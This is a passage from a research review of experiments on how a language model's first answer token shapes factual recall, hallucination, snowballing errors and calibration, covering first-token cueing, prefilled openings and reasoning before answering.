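These figures come from the October 2026 revision. The code for the first version, from March, twice applied the last normalisation step, which rescales the internal state before scoring. The resulting scores agreed with the models' actual top token only 16% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. The first version reported that strengthening the right answer almost never worked in Qwen2.5-3B, but in the revision it recovers 90.7% of first tokens in that model. Ruscio and Thompson also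 changed the prompts and the selection of questions, so the correction may not account for the whole difference. They withdrew their earlier conclusion that models fall into two types, some limited by weak answers and others by strong rivals.

Even when the edit produced the right first token, most full answers were wrong. Many names share a first token, and the model chooses every later token without further help. A separate paper with the same main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), supplies the right first token as text instead of editing the internal state, and reports higher accuracy in all 16 models.

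### The first token of a false statement

If a model commits to a falsehood at one token and then merely continues it, the model should be less certain at that token than afterwards. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked the false or unsupported passages. The study used responses from four older chat models (three versions of Llama 2 and one Mistral model) and measured uncertainty mainly by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens.

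Entropy separated the first token of a marked passage from tokens in unmarked text with an AUROC close to 0.8, meaning that a randomly chosen first token had higher entropy than a randomly chosen token from unmarked text about 80% of the time. For later tokens in the same passage, the AUROC was only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. A typical passage was six to eight tokens long, so for most of a false statement the model was about as certain as it was for ordinary text.

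This fits the idea of an uncertain choice followed by a confident continuation. But the first token of a marked passage often starts a phrase, while most ordinary tokens continue one, and true statements involve uncertain choices too. In 500 full-sentence answers from a tuned Qwen model, Yeom and colleagues found that entropy peaked at the first answer token in both correct and wrong answers, with a large overlap between the two. The signal in Snel and Oh's data also varied greatly between responses. This signal might help software flag suspicious tokens, but it doesn't show that the uncertain token caused the error, or that another token there would have led to a true statement. RAGTruth also covers tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where a hallucination may be unrelated to recall.

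A model can assign a high probability to the first token of a wrong answer, even when it has repeatedly answered the same question correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then put them in a slightly different setting, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project, and the model got some of them wrong. About 20% of these wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral-7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

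### Whether instruction tuning makes models commit too early

The Mistral result is one of several in which instruction tuning concentrates probability on fewer first tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effect with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. If $H$ is the total entropy of a response of $N$ tokens, then

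$$B = e^{H/N}$$

A branching factor of 12 is equivalent to choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at every step, while two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5% give a branching factor of about 1.2. Yang and colleagues found that tuned models had a branching factor two to five times lower than base models overall, and that it could be ten times lower at the start of a response, falling from 12 to 1.2. When they let a small tuned model insert single words where a large base model gave no word a high probability, mostly near the beginning, the base model's later probabilities also became more concentrated. An opening in the style of a tuned model can therefore produce some of the same concentration without any training.

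Comparing released models leaves open which part of their training made the difference. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, dealt with this by changing the amount of tuning directly. They subtracted a base model's parameters from those of its tuned version and added the difference back in varying amounts:

$$\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

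The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much of the change from instruction tuning is applied. A value of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 gives a model with 25% more of the same change. The tasks were random draws, such as a fair coin flip, where the ideal model spreads its probability across the outcomes. As $\alpha$ increased, the probability of the top answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.40 to 0.55 in OLMo-2. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of tokens of extra training, but no instruction tuning, didn't become worse at these tasks, which is good evidence that instruction tuning itself causes the concentration. However, a factual question usually has one right answer, and a good model should concentrate its probability on it.

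Sharpening a distribution doesn't necessarily make it less accurate. Suppose a base model gives the wrong answer, "Lyon", 60% and the correct answer, "Paris", 40%. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them, to about 69% and 31%. Greedy decoding picks "Lyon" in both cases. Sampling now produces "Paris" less often, but it would produce "Paris" more often if "Paris" had started at 60%. If tuning only sharpened the distribution over the first answer token, it could not cause new errors at that step under greedy decoding. To do that, it would have to change the order of the candidates.

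The largest models in Yeom and colleagues' study allow a direct comparison between base and tuned versions:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers with mass ≥ 0.1 | ≥ 0.2 | ≥ 0.4 | Average probability of a wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 34.3% | 54.9% | 41.8% | 27.4% | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, tuned | 36.4% | 44.3% | 40.7% | 35.6% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 37.5% | 55.7% | 39.5% | 20.2% | 0.33 |
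| Llama-3.1-70B, tuned | 44.7% | 53.6% | 47.0% | 37.4% | 0.49 |

The last column covers only commitment failures in which the first token was wrong. Tuning made those tokens much more probable, but it didn't clearly make commitment failures more common. The base models have the higher share at a threshold of 0.1, and the tuned models have it at 0.4. Sharpening alone could produce this pattern. After tuning, the number of wrong first tokens fell from 119 to 114 in Qwen and from 210 to 170 in Llama, and overall accuracy rose. These are totals for each model, so they don't show how often tuning turned a right first token into a wrong one on the same question.

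Instruction tuning makes a model's calibration less reliable. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on this measure, but instruction-tuned models were not reliably so. A user of a tuned model therefore gets less warning when the model nearly gave a different answer, even if the answer is no worse.

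Tuning can also change where in the response the answer appears. Given the same short-answer prompt, two of the smaller Qwen base models put a probability of at least 93% on a blank line as the first token, while the tuned versions went straight to the answer. Yeom and colleagues measured commitment failure at the first token, so the rates for those base models, 1% and 2%, are useless for comparison. Skipping a blank line probably does little harm, since it adds no information, but skipping useful reasoning can do more. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models failed to recall 26% to 34% of facts when they answered directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason first. More than 70% of the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 concerned facts that the model had stored but didn't recall.

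A model's strong preference for one first token does little harm when that token only begins the reasoning. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) gave a tuned Qwen model school mathematics problems and forced it to start with its 20th most likely token instead of its most likely one. The average probability of the forced token was about 50,000 times lower than that of the top token, but accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 85.4%. The model usually started with words like "First" and "Let", which don't commit it to an answer.

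Instruction tuning therefore makes models commit more firmly, and sometimes sooner, but these measurements don't show that it makes them commit to wrong answers more often. There is stronger evidence for the risk that a model answers before doing any reasoning, and tuning can either create or remove that tendency.

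## Experiments that force the first word of a factual answer

Early commitment harms factual recall when the first token belongs to a wrong answer, which the model then completes, or when the model has to answer at once but could have recalled the fact after some reasoning. An opening such as "My answer is:" does almost no harm if the model was about to answer directly anyway. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that change how a response starts and then check whether the answer is right, which probability measurements alone can't show.

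### Supplying the right first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues describe the largest of these experiments, First-Token Cueing, in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They prefill the first token of the correct answer, which they call the cue, and let the model continue with greedy decoding. If the answer is Leonardo da Vinci and the model's vocabulary splits the first name into "Leon" and "ardo", the response begins with "Leon" and the model has to supply the rest. They compare this with the model's response to the same prompt without the cue. They instruct the model to give only the exact answer in both cases, so it cannot reason before answering.

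The researchers tested 16 instruction-tuned open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The English questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and WebQuestions (questions from Google's search suggestions). Another model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the answers. In a sample of 200, its grades matched researcher-checked labels 93% of the time, and nearly all its errors were rejections of correct answers. The main results exclude questions with one-token answers, about a tenth of the English questions, because the cue reveals the whole answer.

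| Model | Errors without the cue | Errors corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 10,875 of 11,593 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 3,856 of 11,593 | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 5,936 of 12,253 | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 3,058 of 12,253 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 10,554 of 12,411 | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 4,006 of 12,411 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

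The cue corrected 40% to 50% of the errors in 13 of the 16 models, and between 20% and 40% in the three with the lowest accuracy. In Llama 3.1 70B, it corrected about 1,430 errors and made about 390 right answers wrong, which raised accuracy from 75.0% to 83.5%.

Forcing a correct first token can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, perhaps because some models were about to use another accepted name. Even on the one-token questions, where the forced token was the complete answer, accuracy reached only 86% to 93% because models sometimes kept writing and turned "Colorado" into "Colorado River" or "Cow" into "Cowpox".

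Larger models gain fewer percentage points from the cue because they make fewer errors without it. The smallest model in each family gained roughly 15 to 25 points and the largest 10 to 13. But the cue corrects nearly the same share of errors at any size once a model has a few billion parameters.

The gain also shrinks as answers get longer, since one token then covers less of the answer. It was 2 to 12 points for answers of five or more tokens. One token also covers less of the answer in some languages. On MKQA, a set of questions translated into many languages, the cue helped every model in all seven languages tested, but by very different amounts. Qwen2.5-72B gained 18.3 points in English and only 3.7 in Russian. Its vocabulary splits Russian into small pieces, so the first token of a Russian answer is a single letter 88% of the time. In English, the same model gained 8.1 points from a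 one-character token and 16.6 from a token of four or more characters.

Sok and colleagues also tried longer pieces of the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all the longer pieces combined. In the largest model of each family, 15% to 19% of errors remained even when the response began with the full correct answer, presumably because the model kept writing after it or the grader rejected it. The highest possible correction rate was therefore 81% to 85%, and the cue's rate of about 45% should be compared with that maximum.

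### Wrong, random and generic openings

The improvement depends on which token the researchers supply. When they prefilled a random token from the vocabulary instead, accuracy fell in all 16 models, by 22.7 points on average.

A plausible wrong token is closer to the mistakes models make in practice. For Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the researchers prefilled the most probable token that was not the first token of the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points, depending on the model and the question set. On TriviaQA, the 70B model scored 82.7% with no prefill, 91.8% with the correct first token and 70.4% with the wrong one.

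The score of 70.4% is high enough to suggest that many of the responses didn't begin wrongly. The model still scored 57.4% when its response had to match an accepted name exactly. The researchers had excluded only the first token of the dataset's main answer, so many of the "wrong" tokens must have started another accepted name or a variant spelling. When the model was already going to start with a wrong token, this control often gives it that same token and changes nothing. For both reasons, the drop of 7 to 15 points probably understates the effect of a truly wrong first token. In a later experiment, the researchers made sure that the wrong token couldn't begin any accepted answer, and it almost never led to a correct one.

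A generic opening had no clear effect. Starting the answer with "Given the question, my answer is:" changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by +0.8, +0.7 and −0.7 points on the three sets. This suggests that developers can use such a phrase to get a clean answer with little effect on accuracy if the model would have answered directly anyway. The experiment did not test the effect on a model that would otherwise have reasoned first, because its prompt already ruled out reasoning.

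The way a developer forces an opening can matter as much as its content. When the researchers prefilled Llama 3.1 8B's response with just the first letter of the correct answer, as a separate token, accuracy fell by 7.1 to 13.0 points. In one case, the correct answer was George Carlin, but the model continued the "G" as Gore Vidal. The model normally writes "George" as one token, so a separate "G" is an unusual start for that name. The researchers then blocked every first token that didn't begin with the right letter and let the model choose among the rest. Exact-match accuracy rose by 10.5 points, although this gave the model the same information as the prefilled letter.

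### Recall or a hint

A correct first token can help a model guess a fact it hasn't stored, just as a person told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. Longer tokens produce larger gains, which suggests that some of the improvement comes from this kind of guessing.

Sok and colleagues first sorted the errors by whether the right start was among the model's likely first tokens, meaning the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. In Llama 3.1 8B it was for 43% of errors, and the cue corrected 54.0% of those. In such cases the model had the right start available and chose another. But the cue also corrected 40.4% of the remaining errors, where the right start was not a likely token. A hint is the most natural explanation for these, so the researchers designed a separate test for questions of this kind, which they call the crossed-cue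 control:

1. They pair two questions with the same type of answer, such as a person, a place or a date. One answer might be Paris and the other London.
2. They check that neither answer's first token could begin an accepted answer to the other question. They also choose pairs in which the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities, and report results for questions where these differ by a factor of at most about 2.7.
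3. They run each question twice, once with its own first token and once with its partner's.
4. They compare the average entropy of the two continuations, taking lower entropy as greater confidence.

Each token is the right way to start the answer to one question and the wrong way to start the other, so any effect specific to the token cancels out. If the token served only as a hint about spelling, the model should be about equally confident after either token.

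| Model | More confident after the right start | Exact match, no cue | Exact match, more confident start | Exact match, right start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 66.7% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 65.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 64.2% | 11.6% | 25.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |

Models changed their answers about as often after a wrong first token as after the right one. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 74% of questions after the right token and on 78% after the wrong token. But all four models were more confident after the right token on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. Choosing the more confident of the two continuations gave 30% to 70% of the improvement that forcing the right token gave.

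Sok and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise a correct start that they fail to produce. The effect is clear but modest, since the model was more confident after the wrong start in at least a third of questions. It also may not reflect knowledge of the particular fact. In the earlier example of the French painter, a model that had learned only the painter's nationality would continue more confidently from the start of "Lyon" than from the start of "Tokyo". The researchers reran the test on Llama 3.1 8B with narrower answer types, such as city and country, and the preference fell only slightly (from 72.2% to 68.8%, counted by pairs of questions). But Lyon and Tokyo are both cities, so the rerun does not rule out this explanation.

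Even if models recognise correct starts, they rarely find them without help. For each question, the researchers took the most probable first token beginning with each of the 26 letters and ten digits, and had Llama 3.1 8B complete all 36. At least one completion was correct for 64.2% of questions. But choosing the completion to which the model gave the highest probability raised exact-match accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. Beam search, a standard method that keeps several partial responses at each step, reached 53.0%.

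On questions where the model's first character was wrong, it continued more confidently from the right character than from a typical alternative 83% of the time, but more confidently than from its own wrong character only 40% of the time. A method that relies on the model's confidence will therefore usually keep the error. Choosing a better first token will probably require outside information, such as a search result.

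### Errors that begin correctly

Yeom and colleagues found that about 80% of commitment failures began with an acceptable token and went wrong later. But most wrong answers fall short of the 20% threshold for a commitment failure, so the failures that began acceptably made up a smaller share of all wrong answers, at 14% in the smallest tuned Qwen model, 35% in the largest, and 37% in the 70B Llama model. The finding therefore conflicts much less than it seems to with the idea that the first token decides the answer.

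Sok and colleagues report a much lower figure, with 7.4% of errors beginning with the right token on average across their 16 models. They counted a start as right only if it matched the dataset's main answer, whereas Yeom and colleagues accepted the start of any listed name. The average from Sok and colleagues also includes many small models, in which such errors are rarer. Some of the answers that Yeom and colleagues counted as going wrong after the right start may be right answers in an unlisted form.

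Ruscio and Thompson excluded these cases from the start, because they studied only questions on which the right first token did not have the highest score. The three studies therefore measured different things:

| Study | Errors it counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sok and colleagues | All wrong answers to questions whose answer has two or more tokens | Supplying the right first token corrects 22–49% |
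| Ruscio and Thompson | Questions on which the right first token did not rank first | Strengthening that token gives a correct full answer in 30.5–38.0% (eight main models) |
| Yeom and colleagues | Wrong answers with at least 20% probability on right first tokens | About 80% begin acceptably and diverge later |

All three results are consistent with the first token being the most important one to get right, while later tokens can still go wrong. More than half of the errors therefore remain when researchers supply the correct first token. Supplying it helps most when the model had already ranked it highly. This corrected 65.5% of errors in which the token had been the model's second to fifth choice, compared with 30.3% of those in which it had ranked below the thousandth.

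*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports an even sharper split between right and wrong responses to the same prompt. For 23 of 25 prompts, the model's probabilities diverged at the first generated step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because once two responses begin with different words, the probabilities of the next token will differ even if neither word is related to the answer.

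### Reasoning before the answer

A model can often reach the same answers without a cue if it reasons first. Sok and colleagues told the models to think step by step, sampled 16 responses to each question, and counted the question as solved if any response was right. By this measure, reasoning corrected 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected in Llama 3.1 8B and 62% of those in the 70B model. It corrected 59% and 47% of all the models' errors, respectively.

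These figures show that the model could produce the right answer, but a user would not necessarily have received it. The researchers used the answer key to find the right attempt among the 16, and with that many attempts, some correct answers may be lucky guesses. A single reasoning attempt with greedy decoding scored well below the cue.

Sok and colleagues treat a correct answer within 16 reasoning attempts as a sign that the model has stored the fact, and attribute this criterion to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. In that paper, however, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested storage without reasoning. They extracted 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to each fact. The model then completed the sentence or answered a question about it. A fact counted as stored if, out of eight samples, most of the gradable responses to either task were right.

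To test recall, they removed the article text and used four questions per fact. Two were in the original direction, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and two were reversed, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as recalled only if most responses to each of the four questions were right, so a model that failed only the reversed questions was counted as not recalling the fact.

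The strongest of the 13 models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, so missing knowledge explains few of their errors on this test. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts that they hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve stored facts, and helps less with working out or guessing the others. The reasoning-trained models also gave the right answer more consistently across samples when they reasoned, so lucky sampling doesn't explain the improvement.

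Demanding an immediate answer reduces recall most for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored obscure ones. Reasoning added 11.3 points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the obscure ones. It also helped more on reversed questions, where GPT-5 gained 19 points, than on direct ones, where it gained 12.

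It is less obvious why reasoning should help with a question that has no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model whose reasoning users can switch on or off.

Their first explanation is that extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, regardless of their content. They replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses simple question templates. A single copy helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and declined beyond 4,000.

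This filler is also forced text at the start of a response, but it improved recall because it delayed the answer, so forcing an opening isn't inherently harmful. The same researchers found no sign that complex questions gained more than simple ones, which fits an effect on retrieval better than one on logic. The proof by Banerjee and colleagues doesn't cover this effect because it concerns only long computations.

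The second explanation is that related facts lead the model to the answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with reasoning switched off. The list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by the share of questions with at least one right answer among up to 100 samples. Some of the model's facts were false, however, and reasoning that contained a false fact was more likely to end in a wrong answer. Accuracy improved when the researchers simulated a system that preferred reasoning without false facts.

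Reasoning models don't necessarily use this ability well on their own. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four of them on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. It concludes that by default the models do not reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that further training with automatically checked answers can improve this reasoning.

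### A wrong first word and the explanation after it

In the experiments described above, the answer is a short name. When a model also explains its answer, a wrong first word can lead to more false statements. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this in ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

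When asked yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time and ChatGPT 98.4% of the time. They were often wrong, and then gave false reasons. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When each model was asked about its false claims in a new conversation, for example whether 13 is a factor of 9677, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. This pattern, in which a model supports an early mistake with claims it would otherwise reject, is called hallucination snowballing.

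Only the senator questions are mainly about recall. The other two sets require calculation or a search through connections, which a model can't always complete within one token. GPT-4 was right on 16.6% of the questions and ChatGPT on 39.9%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. Every question in a set had the same correct answer ("Yes" for the primes, "No" for the others), so a tendency to give the opposite answer would produce such low scores. Zhang and colleagues also didn't force the first word. Starting the response to the same question once with "Yes" and once with "No" would have shown more directly how much of the false explanation came from that word.

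The closest thing to such a test was adding "Let's think step by step" after the question. The models then answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong responses contained a claim that it rejected when asked separately. Reasoning first kept the models from committing to many wrong answers, but a false step in the reasoning could have the same effect as a wrong first word.

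The evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 concerns how one false statement leads to others, not the yes/no questions themselves. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked the individual claims in long answers from Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 models. In the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose with model size, reaching 1.71 at 8 billion parameters. The 8B model was still more accurate than the smallest one. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. Multiplying by the ratios gives roughly 50% and 80% after an unsupported claim.

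Unsupported claims may also cluster because a model has learned little about one part of a topic. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by using only responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims. In a separate experiment, a stronger model scored the candidate tokens as a weaker one generated text. Where the two models' scores disagreed strongly, the decoder reduced the probability of the tokens with the most unusual disagreement. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% in six models. The result is consistent with snowballing. The method held the average disagreement constant, but the stronger model's knowledge may still account for some of the improvement.

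*PHRBench* (2026) tested better-known models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by adding either true or false background text to 460 science and programming questions. Across 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 points lower on average with the false text, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. Models rarely both corrected the false statement and reached the right answer. However, the false text was in the prompt, and training teaches models to use information in the prompt, so the effect could be larger or smaller when the false statement is a model's own first word.

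## Experiments on multiple-choice answers and the start of reasoning

A forced opening helps most on multiple-choice tests, where the prompt already lists the possible answers. It usually makes little difference in mathematics, because the first word only starts the reasoning. On an open factual question, the model has to produce a name without seeing any candidates, and if the first token begins a wrong name, the answer is usually wrong. An opening can still do harm in multiple choice or mathematics if it makes the model skip its reasoning or reason differently.

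### Scoring an answer by its first token

Researchers can score a multiple-choice question without generating any text. They run the model once on the question $x$ and compare the probabilities of the option letters as the next token:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{A, B, C, D\}} p_\theta(a \mid x)$$

This method, known as first-token probability, takes little compute, but it works only if the model is about to state its answer. Often the model is about to write something else, such as "The correct answer is", and nearly all its probability is on tokens that aren't option letters. The method then ranks the letters by the small probabilities that remain. A letter can also have a high probability for purely grammatical reasons, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

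Cappelletti and colleagues tested prefilling as a remedy for both failures. They used eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 14 tests of general knowledge, reading, common sense, science and logic. The opening in the main experiments was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". For comparison, they also tried adding "Please answer only with" and a list of the options to the prompt. The results on MMLU include adaptive calibration error for four of the models:

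| Model | Accuracy, no opening | Accuracy, instruction in prompt | Accuracy, prefill | Calibration error, no opening | Calibration error, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 70.2% | 72.1% | – | – |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 66.0% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4-14B | 76.4% | 78.8% | 79.7% | 0.187 | 0.167 |

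The prefill raised average accuracy across the 14 tests in all eight models, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. The researchers measured calibration error for four models on four tests, and it fell in every case. The largest drop was from 0.444 to 0.252, for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

Ten different wordings of the opening, from "I choose:" to much longer phrases, gave similar accuracy on most tests. One exception was Gemma-7B on a test of moral decisions. The default wording lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 64.3%, while the average over all ten wordings was 70.4%. The paper seems to swap the results of Zephyr-7B and Phi-4-14B on three tests, because each model's scores with the default wording nearly match the other's ten-wording averages. Correcting this would change each model's average gain by less than a point.

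### Better answers or better measurement

Most of the improvement comes from better measurement. The clearest case is Gemma-2-9B, which always started its responses with "The". None of its most probable first tokens was a valid letter, and its MMLU score of 33.9% was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A prefill raised the score to 72.1%, but it can't have taught the model that much. The instruction in the prompt did nearly as well as the prefill, accounting for 23.1 of the 25.9 points that the prefill added over all 14 tests.

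The figures for Llama-3.1-8B support the same conclusion. Cappelletti and colleagues also took the most probable token from the whole vocabulary and counted anything except the correct letter as wrong. The model scored 6.4% on MMLU without the prefill and 64.0% with it. But the prefill also raised the share of answers that were valid letters from 9.5% to 99.3%. Of those valid letters, 67% were correct without the prefill and 64% with it. The two groups contain different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the prefill helped the model choose better when it named an option.

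A more direct check is to let the model write freely and have a second model identify which option it chose. Prefilled first tokens scored about as well as these free responses on most tests, and sometimes better. When Llama-3.1-70B read the responses, free writing scored noticeably higher only on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, and on the harder part of ARC, a science exam. Many of those questions take several steps, which the prefill leaves no room for. A prefilled score is therefore a fair estimate of a model's knowledge, but it can understate the model's ability to work through a problem.

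This also explains why Sok and colleagues found that a nearly identical phrase had almost no effect on open factual questions. They graded the whole response, so there was no scoring problem for the phrase to fix.

Committing to an answer early does little harm in multiple choice because the model only has to recognise the right answer among a few options. One letter is also a complete answer, so a correct start can't turn into a wrong name, as "Adam" did when the model continued it as "Adam Levine". But a prefill doesn't always make the model produce a valid letter. With a prefill, Ministral-8B's share of valid first tokens on Social IQa, a test of social common sense, fell from 94.3% to 71.5%, and its accuracy over the whole vocabulary fell from 71.9% to 56.7%.

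### Confidence before and after reasoning

When a single token settles the answer, its probability can also serve as a confidence score. Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, used the first token in this way to decide when a model needed help with a classification task, such as assigning a topic to a news article. They measured the model's uncertainty without forcing any token. Their score is

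$$U = \log_{10}\!\left(H\,(1 - q)^2 + 10^{-8}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the 50 most probable first tokens and $q$ is the share of the training examples that have the predicted label. The small constant keeps the logarithm defined when $H$ is zero. The factor $(1-q)^2$ makes the same hesitation count for more when the predicted label is rare. If $H$ is 0.5, for example, the score is about −1.10 for a label that covers 60% of the examples and −0.35 for one that covers 5%.

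Their system fills the prompt with the lowest-scoring examples that the model classified correctly. When a new text scores above a threshold, it retrieves similar labelled examples and asks the model again. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on six datasets rose from 72.06% with randomly chosen examples to 73.81% with the selected ones, and to 78.09% with selective retrieval.

Retrieving examples for every text gave only 72.34% accuracy, but nearly all of the gap from selective retrieval comes from one dataset, CB, where constant retrieval cut accuracy from 78.57% to 48.21%. The CB scores are consistent with a test of only 56 items. On the other five datasets, selective and constant retrieval average 77.3% and 77.2%. The more reliable benefit of selective retrieval is that it saves computation, because the system retrieved examples about half as often. The score is useful for flagging likely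 errors, but only to a limited extent. On the hardest dataset, setting aside the 20% of texts with the highest scores raised accuracy on the rest from about 51% to 60.9%, so many low-scoring answers were still wrong.

A first-token probability means something different after the model has reasoned. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 MMLU questions twice. One prompt demanded only the letter, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning before it. Reasoning first made the models more accurate, but it also made them more confident, and their confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. The calibration errors for five of the models were:

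| Model | All questions, letter only | All questions, reasoning first | Same answer both times, letter only | Same answer both times, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, reasoning made calibration worse in five of the seven models and better in the two GPT-4o models. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, calibration became worse in all seven. Accuracy on those questions did not change, so the difference comes entirely from confidence.

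This is probably because the model computes the letter's probability from both the question and its own reasoning. Suppose a model reasons its way to B in 60% of attempts and to C in 40%. In each attempt, the text just before the answer argues for one option, so the model may give that letter a probability of 99%. That figure measures how well the letter fits the reasoning in that attempt and leaves out the chance that another attempt would reach the other answer.

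Sampling many attempts would reveal the disagreement, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling and found that base models were well calibrated in mathematics when they answered directly, but underconfident when they reasoned first. The models' most common answer to school mathematics problems was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

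Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how base models learn. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of that answer would improve the model's predictions, so training should remove the error if the correction is easy to learn. The correction requires the model to estimate, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to give that answer. It can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but not for a problem whose answer emerges only after a page of working.

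The researchers tested this by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models that predicted, from the question alone, how often the model would give each answer. Calibration was better where the add-ons predicted well. The argument applies only to training that rewards accurate probabilities. In one family of Mistral models, calibration stayed good after fine-tuning on example responses but became much worse after training on preferences between responses.

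Demanding an immediate answer can therefore keep a model's confidence a better guide to whether it is right, but lowers accuracy on problems that need working. Where reasoning adds little, accuracy may not suffer. On subjects such as history and moral disputes, Fu and colleagues found that reasoning barely changed accuracy, and often lowered it, but still made the models more confident in their wrong answers. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a dedicated reasoning model.

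### The first word of a solution

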